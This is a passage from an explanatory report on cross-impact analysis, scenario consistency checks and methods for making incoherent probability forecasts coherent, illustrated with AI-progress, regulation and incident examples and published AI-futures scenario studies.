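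Jackson and Lawton also derived bounds on the chance that several events all happen or all fail to happen, and suggested that these bounds could replace the simulation. Random plays estimate the chances of rare combinations poorly. A scenario with a 1-in-10,000 chance will turn up only about ten times in 100,000 plays, so the estimate of its probability could easily be wrong by a third.

### Limits on the multiplier

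Newer methods ask by what factor one event changes the probability of another. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, define this *cross-impact multiplier* as

C = P(A if B) / P(A) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

A multiplier of 1 means that the events are independent. Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the multiplier must be the same in both directions. Ten events therefore need only 45 multipliers instead of 90 conditional probabilities. In the linked distribution, M doubles the chance of I from 20% to 40%, and I doubles the chance of M from 40% to 80%. In Gordon's sample matrix, however, the multiplier for events 1 and 2 is 1.25 in one direction and 2.4 in the other.

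The multiplier also has a maximum. Two events cannot happen together more often than the less likely one happens, so

C ≤ 1 / max(P(A), P(B))

The illustrative panel gave an incident (I) a 20% chance, rising to 60% if M happens, which is a multiplier of 3. Since M has a 40% chance, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. The same multiplier applies in the other direction, so a multiplier of 3 would raise M from 40% to an impossible 120% if the incident happened.

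The multiplier's permitted range is narrow for likely events. If A has an 80% chance and B has a 70% chance, the chance of both happening must be between 50% and 70%, so the multiplier must be between 0.89 and 1.25. One event can make another ten times as likely only if both have a probability of 10% or less.

When exactly one of several possible answers to a question will be right, an event that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely. The multipliers for all the answers, weighted by the answers' probabilities, must therefore average 1. For the panel, M alone contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the multiplier for "no M" would have to be negative.

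A matrix can follow all these rules and still be incoherent. In the earlier example, three companies each have a 50% chance of releasing a system, and each pair has a 10% chance of both doing so. Every multiplier is 0.4, which is within the limits, but no joint distribution fits all three pairs. Checking the whole matrix still requires the test from the second section.

### Multiplying the odds instead

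Gordon's procedure avoids probabilities above 100% by multiplying the *odds*, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. With a multiplier of K, the new probability of A is

P(A if B) = K × P(A) / [1 − P(A) + K × P(A)]

An event with a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 0.75, or a probability of 43%, and even multiplying them by 1,000 would leave the probability below 100%. Turoff and Bañuls (2011) use a related scale that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, with zero meaning a 50% chance.

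Using odds multipliers keeps each single update possible but makes contradictions harder to notice. The panel's change from 20% to 60% multiplies the odds by 6, which looks unremarkable, but the change is still impossible.

The odds multiplier is also not the same in both directions. If the analyst uses 3 for both M's effect on I and I's effect on M, the chance that both happen is 17.1% when calculated from one effect and 13.3% from the other. The ratio of the odds of I with M to the odds of I without M is the same in both directions. It is 9.3 in the linked distribution, and it can take any positive value for two events whose probabilities are not 0% or 100%. But three such ratios can still conflict, and Salo and colleagues suggest that people may find comparisons involving an event not happening harder to judge.

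Haapasalo (2025), in *Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis*, compared the plain multiplier with the odds version. The two methods gave similar results for the most probable scenarios but significantly different results for the rest. Haapasalo found no practical advantage in using odds, but the differences in the less probable scenarios could matter a great deal to anyone worried about rare disasters.

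### From impacts to constraints

Like the linear test, the method of Salo and colleagues treats the probability of every scenario as an unknown. Each expert statement limits the values these unknowns can take, and no random plays are needed. Experts can give ranges instead of exact numbers and consider factors with more than two outcomes, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress.

Statements about marginal and conditional probabilities are linear, but a multiplier requires

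P(A and B) = C × P(A) × P(B)

If the experts gave exact marginals, the right-hand side is a known number and the linear program still works. If they gave only ranges, the equation multiplies two unknowns. The problem is then quadratic and harder to solve, although commercial software can handle moderately large sets of scenarios.

Salo and colleagues recommend checking coherence during the interview. Before the expert answers each new question, the program finds the lowest and highest answers consistent with the earlier ones. Suppose the panel gives its usual marginals, a multiplier of 2.33 for M and L, and a multiplier of 2.25 for M and I. M and L then have a joint probability of 28%, and M and I have one of 18%. The program would report that the multiplier for L and I must be between 1 and 3.33. A panel that thinks the law cuts the chance of an incident to a third would learn at once that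 it must revise either that view or an earlier answer.

However, the order of the questions can affect the result. If an answer falls outside the permitted range, the simplest solution is to change that answer, even when an earlier one was the mistake. Showing people the range may also influence their answers. An interviewer could reduce both problems by asking for each answer before revealing the range, then reviewing all the answers involved in a conflict.

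### Fitting a distribution to conflicting answers

Experts do not always have time for this, so Roponen and Salo developed a method that accepts contradictory answers. It keeps the experts' marginal probabilities and looks for the joint distribution that comes closest to their multipliers. For each pair of outcomes, it takes the probability q(A and B) under the new distribution and compares it with the one the experts' answers imply. It then makes the sum of the squared differences as small as possible:

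minimise the sum of [q(A and B) − C × P(A) × P(B)]²

The panel's answers imply a 24% chance that both M and I occur. With the marginals fixed, the closest possible value is 20%, so the method lowers the multiplier from 3 to 2.5. But this leaves no chance of an incident without automated research, the implausible result from the first section. Holding the marginals fixed treats only the multipliers as wrong, though the panel may have been more confident about M's effect than about the overall chance of an incident.

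Roponen and Salo applied the method to the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces. Experts considered 11 factors with three outcomes each, giving 177,147 possible scenarios. They rated the impacts from −3 to 3, and the researchers converted the ratings into multipliers from 1/3 to 3.

The experts' answers contained many contradictions. In the part of the matrix that Haapasalo (2024) reprints, the experts judged that stable growth in the 3D-printing industry would double the chance of a medium fall in printing costs without changing the chances of a small or a large fall. This moved the probabilities of a small, medium and large fall from 50%, 40% and 10% to 50%, 80% and 10%, which sum to 140%.

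Fitting all the scenarios at once took too much computer memory, so the program added one factor at a time and ignored links that the experts considered unimportant. The calculation then took 3.9 seconds on a laptop. The result was a 41% chance that 3D printing would not play a major role in supplying spare parts in either peacetime or a crisis.

The precision of such figures can be misleading, because judgments about pairs do not determine a joint distribution. Even if the Finnish experts had rated every pair, they would have given only 495 multipliers for 177,147 scenarios. Many distributions can fit the answers equally well, and Roponen and Salo's software tends to choose one in which the scenario probabilities are fairly even. Roponen and Salo suggest searching for other distributions that fit just as well. If the probability of an important scenario varies widely among them, the experts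 have not really forecast it.

### Upper and lower bounds on risk

Instead of choosing one distribution, Salo and colleagues find the highest and lowest risk among all the distributions that fit the experts' statements. If the chance of harm in scenario s is u(s), the total risk is

u(s₁) × P(s₁) + u(s₂) × P(s₂) + …

Suppose a ministry sets up a fund for AI incidents. An incident has a 50% chance of exhausting the fund if AI does most AI research, and a 10% chance if it does not. The panel's marginals alone allow the joint probability of M and I to range from zero to 20%, so the fund has between a 2% and a 10% chance of running out. If the panel adds that the multiplier for M and I is between 1 and 2, the range shrinks to between 5.2% and 8.4%. A ministry willing to accept a 9% risk then doesn't need a more precise estimate.

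The plan passes if the upper bound is below the acceptable level and fails if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the analyst needs more information. The conclusion is only as reliable as the experts' ranges, since a true multiplier of 2.4 would put the ministry's risk at almost 9.7%.

Salo and colleagues illustrated the method with a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. They considered nine factors, including earthquakes, cracks and the decay of concrete barriers, which combine into 1,152 scenarios. An earlier model supplied the ranges, such as that a major earthquake makes rapid decay of the barriers between 1.6 and 7 times as likely. The program then calculated the highest possible chance that radiation would exceed a safety threshold:

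| Information used | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| Marginal probabilities only | 57.6% |
| Also multipliers for factors that affect each other | 57.1% |
| Also near-independence among six of the factors | 42.7% |

The six factors, which include earthquakes and cracks, are those that no other factor in the model influences. Near-independence meant that the multiplier for any two of them had to lie between 0.995 and 1.005. The researchers stress that the figures are illustrative and do not show whether the real repository is safe. They published only upper bounds, so the table does not show how wide the range of possible risks was.

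The table shows how much the bound depends on links that experts believe are absent. Adding the known connections barely lowered the bound, because the six factors could still all go wrong together. Requiring near-independence lowered it by over 14 percentage points. Someone who assumes independence without saying so when combining AI forecasts may be making the most important assumption in the analysis.

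### Why a few scenarios can understate risk

Many scenario planners do not use probabilities. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recalls that the early planners at Shell and elsewhere adamantly opposed them. Some forms of cross-impact analysis also omit probabilities. Cross-impact balances, for example, score how well outcomes fit together and keep only the scenarios that pass a consistency test.

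Salo and colleagues argue that leaving out scenarios that fail the consistency test is dangerous when the aim is to estimate risk. The total risk is a sum over all scenarios, so omitting some makes it too low unless the analyst gives the rest more weight. In one published example of cross-impact balances, only three of 324 scenarios passed the test.

The first section's table of independent events shows how this can happen. Its three most likely combinations are no events, M only, and L only. They cover 70% of the probability, and a planner could reasonably choose them as the main scenarios. But none of them includes an incident, which has a 20% chance of happening.

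Salo and colleagues accept that analysts can avoid the problem by deliberately adding dangerous scenarios and allowing for the ones they leave out, but they object that without probabilities, nobody can check whether the allowance is large enough. This is a strong objection to declaring something safe on the basis of a few scenarios. Salo and colleagues acknowledge that it is much weaker when a company only wants its managers to think through several different futures.

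### Use in AI forecasting

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed ten techniques from other industries. They suggested that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence use one of these, cross-impact analysis, for especially important decisions, such as whether to deploy a new model. A company could list events such as a rival's release, a new funding round or the founding of another AI company. Experts would estimate how each event affects the others, and the company could then test how its own release might change the competition.

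Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with their own staff and existing software, and to ask for probabilities instead of scores from −3 to 3. They only "encourage" cross-impact analysis but strongly recommend the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts after reading each other's anonymous answers. They warn that cross-impact analysis is complicated and can take months, and they found theoretical arguments that it improves accuracy but no empirical studies. They note that simulations concentrate on likely scenarios and may miss catastrophes, a weakness that the risk bounds of Salo and colleagues would largely avoid.

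Probabilistic applications to AI seem very rare. Koessler and Schuett cite a study of humanoid robots that examined which of the necessary technologies were related, and work by Kilian and colleagues that produced four groups of possible AI futures. The closest probabilistic examples concern other technologies, such as the Finnish study of 3D printing and Laurila's (2023) student thesis on drones, *Technology forecasting with a probabilistic cross-impact method*. McCaslin and colleagues did ask for a full joint distribution in their conditional trees, but only over four warning signs and extinction.

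The number of questions is one obstacle. Ten AI events form 45 pairs, and judging them all would take 45 minutes at the pace of McCaslin and colleagues' quick forecasts, or 15 hours at the pace of their careful ones. The 39 tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues form 741 pairs. Researchers could ask only about pairs that experts expect to be strongly connected, but the nuclear example suggests that they should also ask the experts to confirm that the other pairs are nearly independent.

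Another difficulty is that a company decides whether to release its own model. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of releasing a similar model within three months. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, no event can multiply this chance by more than 1.67. But even a multiplier within that limit would only measure the company's release as evidence about what the rival will do, not the release's effect on the rival. The company would have to estimate that effect separately.

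## Checking whether a scenario is internally consistent

Scenario planners who avoid probabilities can still check whether the outcomes in a scenario, such as slow AI progress, strict regulation and few incidents, fit together. In *morphological analysis*, planners delete scenarios that contain incompatible outcomes. With *cross-impact balances*, they keep a scenario only if, for each outcome, the other outcomes support it at least as strongly as they support any alternative to it. They call the remaining scenarios *consistent*. Unlike coherence, consistency describes a single combination of outcomes and involves no probabilities.

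### Deleting incompatible pairs

Suppose an analyst considers AI progress (slow or fast), regulation (light or strict) and incidents (few or many). These factors give eight combinations and 12 pairs of outcomes from different factors. The analyst checks each pair and decides that many incidents cannot occur with slow progress or with strict regulation. Three combinations contain at least one of these excluded pairs, so five remain.

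Checking pairs of outcomes saves a lot of effort when there are many factors. Ten factors with three outcomes each form 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs, and ruling out one pair removes a ninth of the combinations. However, three outcomes can be incompatible even if each pair of them is compatible, so analysts sometimes check triplets too.

If the deleted combinations are impossible, the analyst has done the first step of the linear test for coherence, but analysts often delete combinations for other reasons.

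### Five scenarios from 512 combinations

In July 2025, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, published five scenarios for policymakers: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, which has described its method in detail. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and cut them to nine yes-or-no factors, chosen to be as causally independent as possible. Nine such factors form 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and gives these examples:

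| Discarded combination | Reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment method | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, with no multilateral agreement | The team assumes both cannot be true while companies lead development |
| Powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) without large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy |
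| An escalating US–China AI rivalry without automated AI research | AI would probably not become a high enough security priority |

These four rules alone leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Only the second comes close to a logical contradiction. The team defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors, and a narrow US lead as less than a year, so an American company could not satisfy both. But elsewhere in its method description, the team defines the US lead as *at least* a year, in which case an American front-runner would make both statements true.

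The team says it dropped the third combination "not because it is unlikely" but to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This is reasonable when choosing what policymakers should read, but it would be a serious mistake in a coherence test. For example, if the first rule described what is possible, every world without automated AI research would have a scalable alignment method, so a forecaster who gave automated research a 40% chance would have to give such a method at least a 60% chance.

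The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and revised them with feedback from 20 experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but the feedback persuaded it to add an ending in which the rivalry lasts without open war. It decided against giving the scenarios likelihoods because it wanted readers to consider each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

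The British government has used morphological analysis for AI scenarios too, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The government's updated set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, warns that the scenarios are not predictions and that the future may combine elements from all of them. A consistency check might have removed such a combination.

### Four futures from a survey of ratings

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) combines morphological analysis with a survey. It divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the strength of international governance, and gives each dimension three or four possible conditions. The conditions can be combined in 15,116,544 ways. People from AI research, risk analysis and online AI safety forums rated the conditions one at a time. The survey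 received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact.

The study then gave each pair of conditions the average of their two ratings. For example, human-level AI had a likelihood of 51% and a competitive race to develop it had 55%, so the pair received 53%. But the probability that both happen can be at most 51%. An average of two different numbers is always higher than the lower one, so the method breaks the upper Fréchet bound for every pair with unequal ratings.

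The ratings are best read as scores. Respondents rated the arrival of advanced AI at 42% for within 20 years, 66% for 20 to 40 years and 43% for later. These add up to 151%, so they are not coherent as probabilities. Kilian and colleagues had told respondents to judge each condition independently and described the survey as a ranking exercise.

This affects the study's correlations between dimensions, which reach 0.994. The researchers averaged the ratings within each dimension before calculating these correlations. If every respondent's likelihoods for the three arrival periods had summed to 100%, everyone's average would have been 33%, and it could not have correlated with anything. The likelihood correlations may therefore partly reflect a tendency of some people to give higher ratings than others.

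The researchers removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, which left 1,120, and a clustering program sorted these into four groups with similar scores. From the groups they wrote four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward and progress is slow | After 40 years |
| Accelerating Change | Companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt | In 20 to 40 years |
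| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many simple AI systems develop general abilities by interacting | In 20 to 40 years |
| Emergence | An arms race ends in a sudden jump in capability | Within 20 years |

Respondents considered Emergence the least likely of the four but the most consequential. The scenarios may be useful for discussion, but the clustering did little to test whether their parts fit together. Two pairs can have similar scores because they are equally alarming, even if they could never occur together.

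Koessler and Schuett cite this study as a use of cross-impact analysis, but the survey had no questions about how one condition would affect another. Its call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, explains that people would rate single elements so that the model could find combinations nobody had considered. Kilian's next paper on the subject, *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), is mostly a research agenda. It proposes simulations of companies and governments and an index of how AI is changing society. It also includes a diagram of influences in which, for example, race dynamics make conflict more likely and disinformation reduces trust. Experts could turn such a diagram into a cross-impact matrix by scoring each influence.

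### Scoring how outcomes support each other

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. Experts score how much each outcome promotes or hinders every outcome of the other factors, usually from −3 to 3. Here are some invented scores for the three factors above:

| Influence of | Slow progress | Fast progress | Light regulation | Strict regulation | Few incidents | Many incidents |
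|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | | | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Fast progress | | | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Light regulation | −2 | 2 | | | −1 | 1 |
| Strict regulation | 2 | −2 | | | 1 | −1 |
| Few incidents | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | | |
| Many incidents | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | | |

The expert who gave these scores thinks that fast progress leads governments to regulate lightly for fear of falling behind, and that many incidents have a weaker, opposite effect. Each outcome's scores for a given factor sum to zero, because whatever promotes strict regulation must hinder light regulation. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) recommends making the scores sum to zero but does not require it.

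To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible outcome receives from the scenario's other outcomes. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no alternative has a higher total than the chosen outcome. In symbols, let zᵢ be the chosen outcome for factor i, and let Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) be its score for outcome l of factor j. For every factor j and every alternative l,

C₁ⱼ(z₁, zⱼ) + C₂ⱼ(z₂, zⱼ) + … ≥ C₁ⱼ(z₁, l) + C₂ⱼ(z₂, l) + …

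In the scenario with fast progress, light regulation and many incidents, fast progress gets 2 from light regulation and −1 from many incidents, for a total of 1. Slow progress gets −1, so fast progress passes. With two outcomes per factor and these scores, the alternative's total is always the negative of the chosen outcome's total, so a scenario survives if none of its totals is negative:

| Scenario | Total for progress | Total for regulation | Total for incidents | Result |
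|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, light, few | −3 | −1 | 1 | Rejected |
| Slow, light, many | −1 | −3 | −1 | Rejected |
| Slow, strict, few | 1 | 1 | 3 | **Survives** |
| Slow, strict, many | 3 | 3 | −3 | Rejected |
| Fast, light, few | 3 | 3 | −3 | Rejected |
| Fast, light, many | 1 | 1 | 3 | **Survives** |
| Fast, strict, few | −1 | −3 | −1 | Rejected |
| Fast, strict, many | −3 | −1 | 1 | Rejected |

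The two remaining scenarios are a cautious world and a reckless one. The reckless one depends heavily on a single judgement. Suppose the expert decides that many incidents promote strict regulation by 2 instead of 1, and hinder light regulation by the same amount. In the reckless world, light and strict regulation then both total zero, and the scenario passes only because the rule allows ties. If the expert raises the score to 3, strict regulation leads by 1 to −1 and the reckless world is rejected, leaving only the cautious one.

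Weimer-Jehle measures this fragility with a *consistency margin*, the smallest lead that any chosen outcome has over its best alternative. The reckless world's margin is 2 with the original scores and 0 after the first change.

The method can also reveal indirect effects. Weimer-Jehle gives an example of five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. In one, everyone is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other.

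Adding up scores assumes that each influence works the same way whatever else happens. An expert who thinks that incidents lead to regulation only when progress is slow cannot express this in the basic matrix.

### Updating an inconsistent scenario

A computer can test millions of combinations, or it can start with any scenario and repeatedly repair it. The usual repair procedure changes all failing factors simultaneously, each to the outcome with the highest total, then recalculates. For example, with the original scores, the scenario with slow progress, strict regulation and many incidents has only one failing factor, incidents. Changing "many" to "few" gives the cautious world, where the procedure stops.

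Sometimes the updating never reaches a consistent scenario. For example, a scenario with fast progress, strict regulation and few incidents fails on all three factors, so the computer reverses all of them. The result is slow progress with light regulation and many incidents, which also fails on all three, so the next step returns to the start. Because the number of scenarios is finite, updating under a fixed rule always ends in either a consistent scenario or a repeating cycle.

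Of the eight starting points, two end in the cautious world (counting that world itself), two in the reckless world and four in the cycle. But these numbers depend on the updating rule. If the computer changes only the factor with the largest shortfall at each step, the cycle disappears, and four starting points end in the cautious world and four in the reckless world. Weimer-Jehle notes that the updating rule never changes which scenarios are consistent, but it can change the cycles and how many starting points lead to each outcome.

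Some matrices have no consistent scenario. Suppose many incidents lead to strict regulation and few incidents lead to light regulation, while strict regulation prevents incidents and light regulation allows them. In each of the four combinations, one outcome undermines the other, so none is consistent. Updating the scenario produces a cycle in which incidents bring strict regulation, regulation ends the incidents, governments relax the rules, and the incidents return. This history is believable, even though the world would be in one of the rejected combinations at any given time.

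### Consistent scenarios can be improbable

The scores describe how factors influence outcomes, but not how likely each outcome was to begin with. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of many incidents is generally 5%, and that fast progress and light regulation each double it. With both, the chance is 20%. The matrix would show both factors promoting many incidents, so the method could keep the scenario with many incidents and reject the one with few, even though the rejected scenario is four times as likely.

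A scenario can be improbable even when each outcome in it is the most likely one. Suppose that, if a law encouraging ten AI companies to publish their safety tests passes, each company independently has a 60% chance of doing so. Publishing is then the most likely outcome for each company, but the chance that all ten publish is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Any test of probabilities must therefore include the rejected scenarios. All eight combinations of the three factors are possible, so any probabilities for the three factors are coherent, such as 40% for fast progress and 70% for light regulation. If the cautious and reckless worlds were the only possible ones, fast progress, light regulation and many incidents would always occur together and would need the same probability, so this forecast would appear incoherent. Salo and colleagues argue that dropping the rejected scenarios can also make the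 total risk look too low.

Researchers sometimes treat consistency as a sign of probability. In *Polycrisis Core Model*, Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) used cross-impact balances to study the world in 2040. Their model has 11 factors, including climate, conflict and the spread of information technology, and they made over 1,800 judgements about how the factors' possible outcomes affect each other. Of 4.05 million combinations of outcomes, 11 were consistent, and the researchers call these "the world's most probable futures". Nine of them are variations on a decline into poverty and authoritarianism, one is a general collapse, and one is a great improvement in human wellbeing.

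The researchers argue that consistent scenarios reinforce themselves, so the world should settle into one and stay there. This is a reason to take these scenarios seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely each one is. Updating led over three million combinations to the nine scenarios of decline and only about ten thousand to the hopeful one. These figures give every starting point equal weight, even those very unlike the present, and they can change with the updating rule, as the example above shows.

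The results may also be fragile. Of the six scenarios that attracted the most starting points, five had a consistency margin of zero, so a one-point change to a single score could eliminate any of them. The scores mostly reflect how confident the team was that an influence exists, rather than how strong it is. Several well-established but weak influences could therefore outweigh a strong one that the team was less sure about.

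### A language model as the expert panel

Filling in a large matrix takes experts a long time. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do it instead. They studied Germany's energy transition to 2050 rather than the future of AI, but they suggest using the method in other fields.

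The model played five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. The simulated experts had instructions to challenge each other and not to agree too quickly, but they had to reach a consensus on every item. They chose 15 factors with three outcomes each, such as low, medium or high public acceptance. They then scored the influences and rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5. They could also add rules for combined influences, such as one that strengthens the effect of fast permitting on the electricity grid when public acceptance is high.

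Ross and Ross used the confidence ratings to test robustness. They simulated 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps 10,000 times, changing the scores at random in each run, with larger changes where confidence was low. They also added random disturbances during the updating. A scenario that stays consistent in most runs does not depend on one exact score.

A second simulated panel of ten stakeholders, including industry, households and environmental groups, compared four of the resulting paths and chose one. That path brings emissions in line with Germany's net-zero goal by 2050 and gives hydrogen only a limited role. But the panel had been instructed to prefer paths that reach net zero, so its choice is not evidence that Germany will reach it.

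The simulated panel is fast and cheap, and its more than 250,000 words of transcripts let readers trace the reasoning behind each score. However, the same model played all five experts, so they may share its mistakes, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent people. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts. They also warn that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still not make sense as a story.

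The simulations produce percentages, such as the share of runs in which Germany reaches net zero by a given year, but these are not forecasts. Ross (2026) explains in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, a follow-up that uses the same data, that such shares only count runs and are not probabilities from a joint distribution. They depend partly on the size of the random changes, which the simulated experts had also chosen.

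## Changing incoherent forecasts into coherent ones

When a set of forecasts fails the coherence test, a planner who needs to use it has to change at least one number. *Coherentization* replaces the set with a nearby coherent one. The usual rule is the *coherent approximation principle*, from Osherson and Vardi's *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006), which is to choose the coherent set closest to the stated one. If the stated probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, the analyst looks for coherent probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that minimise

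(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …

The square root of this minimum is an incoherence measure, and it is zero if the forecasts were coherent already.

The illustrative panel gave 40% to AI doing most AI research (M), 30% to a licensing law (L), and 20% to a $10 billion incident (I). It also gave a 60% chance of an incident if M happens, which implies 24% for M and I together. The only conflict is that this 24% exceeds the 20% for I alone. The sum of squared changes is smallest when both numbers move by the same amount, so both become 22%. The distance moved is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028. M and L don't change, and the chance of an incident if M happens falls from 60% to 55%.

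The answer depends on which numbers the analyst enters. The panel forecast 60% for I if M happens and never gave the 24% figure itself. The coherent set nearest to the panel's actual answers has M at 38.4%, I at 22.7% and the conditional forecast at 59%. If the analyst enters the conditional forecast directly, the coherent sets no longer form a polytope, so the guarantee described below does not apply.

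Small changes can be enough to make people's incoherent forecasts coherent. Osherson, Lane and colleagues tried this in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, using college students' estimates of the probabilities of weather events. Every student's estimates were incoherent, but there were coherent sets of estimates close to them.

### Other ways to measure distance

A common alternative to squared distance is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p, q), which is also used in the value-of-information formula for conditional trees. The analyst minimises the sum of D(p, q) over all the forecasts, where p is the repaired probability and q is the stated one. When two forecasts must be equal, squared distance gives their mean, while Kullback–Leibler gives the probability whose odds are the geometric mean of their odds. The difference is trivial for the panel, 21.9% instead of 22%,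 but it matters more for rare events. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by 2040 but only a 1% chance by 2060, squared distance moves both to 5.5%, while Kullback–Leibler moves both to 3.2%.

The methods also differ when the probabilities of competing outcomes don't add up to 100%. Minimising squared distance adds the same amount to each probability, while minimising binary Kullback–Leibler multiplies all the odds by the same factor. Scaling the probabilities to 100% minimises a third distance, which is related to Kullback–Leibler. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) compares this third distance with squared distance. The table shows repairs of two sets of forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, the first of which is the medians from the section on pooling.

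| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 30%, 30%, 10% | 90%, 25%, 3% |
| Squared distance | 40%, 40%, 20% | 82.5%, 17.5%, 0% |
| Binary Kullback–Leibler | 42%, 42%, 16% | 83%, 15%, 2% |
| Scaling | 43%, 43%, 14% | 76%, 21%, 3% |

In the second set, minimizing squared distance gives rapid progress a probability of zero. Subtracting 6 points from each outcome would make that probability negative, so it is set to zero and the other two fall by more than 6 points to make up the difference. Squared distance is probably a poor choice here for anyone who cares about unlikely outcomes.

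### A repair that always improves the score

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that incoherent forecasts can be made coherent in a way that improves their total accuracy score, however the events turn out.

The theorem concerns *proper* scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster expects to minimise by being honest. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. Absolute error is not proper, because the same person can lower their expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by exaggerating from 60% to 65%.

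Under any continuous proper rule, with penalties added up over the events, for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, which is never true for a set that is already coherent. The nearest coherent set always has this advantage if the measure of distance matches the scoring rule. Squared distance matches squared error, and binary Kullback–Leibler divergence matches the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines how far the result holds for other kinds of proper rule.

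The panel's repair can be checked by hand. M and L did not change, so only the forecasts for I and for "M and I" matter:

| What happens | Penalty for 20% and 24% | Penalty for 22% and 22% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.0400 + 0.0576 = 0.0976 | 0.0484 + 0.0484 = 0.0968 | 0.0008 |
| M and I both happen | 0.6400 + 0.5776 = 1.2176 | 0.6084 + 0.6084 = 1.2168 | 0.0008 |
| I happens without M | 0.6400 + 0.0576 = 0.6976 | 0.6084 + 0.0484 = 0.6568 | 0.0408 |

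Each possible world is a corner of the polytope, and the squared-error penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the world that comes true. Moving a forecast from outside the polytope straight to the nearest face brings it closer to every corner, so the penalty falls whichever world comes true. In the first two rows the corner is on that face, so by Pythagoras' theorem the penalty falls by exactly the squared distance moved, 0.028², or about 0.0008. In the third row the corner is beyond the face, so the penalty falls by more.

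A repair that doesn't match the scoring rule can make the forecasts score worse. In the catastrophe example, the Kullback–Leibler repair moved 10% and 1% to 3.2% each. If the catastrophe then happens by 2040, the squared-error penalty rises from 1.79 to 1.87. Kullback–Leibler divergence also changes when p and q swap places, and Pettigrew points out that the guarantee covers only the version given above.

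### A small gain and no promise of a good forecast

The repair guarantees the panel a reduction of 0.0008 in a penalty of between about 0.1 and 1.2. Nearly all of the penalty depends on whether an incident happens, which the repair doesn't help predict. If there is no incident, a panel that had said 5% for I and 4% for "M and I" would have a penalty of only 0.004.

The theorem only compares the repaired set with the original. It cannot rank coherent sets, because no coherent set beats another in every outcome. A repaired set can also still score badly. Suppose a panel gave 100% to M, 98% to I and 100% to M and I both happening. The repair would leave M at 100% and change the other two forecasts to 99%. If no incident happened, the panel's penalty would fall only from 1.9604 to 1.9602.

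The guarantee also covers only total accuracy, so individual forecasts can get worse. If there is no incident, the panel's original 20% for I was more accurate than the repaired 22%. A ministry that uses only the forecast for I is then worse off, even though the panel's forecasts as a whole have improved.

### Zero probability at the edge

The most serious weakness of the repair is that it puts both I and "M and I" at 22%, which leaves zero probability for an incident without automated research. This is the implausible result from the first section, which the panel never stated. A ministry that took the repaired numbers literally would set nothing aside for incidents unless AI was doing most AI research.

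This problem is general because the coherent forecasts closest to an incoherent set are always on the boundary of what is coherent. When the forecasts break an inequality, such as the rule that "M and I" cannot be likelier than I, the correction gives some possible combination zero probability. In this example, it sets the two probabilities equal, which rules out I without M. Measuring closeness with Kullback–Leibler divergence does not help, since it also sets them equal. The problem need not arise when the only fault is that the probabilities add up to the wrong total, as the first set of forecasts for AI progress shows.

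In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's follow-up survey, the AI experts' medians were 15% for explosive growth by 2070 and 5% by 2100. The nearest coherent pair is 10% and 10%, which leaves no chance of such growth beginning between 2070 and 2100. The wording of the two questions probably caused the contradiction, in which case this repair would average answers to different questions.

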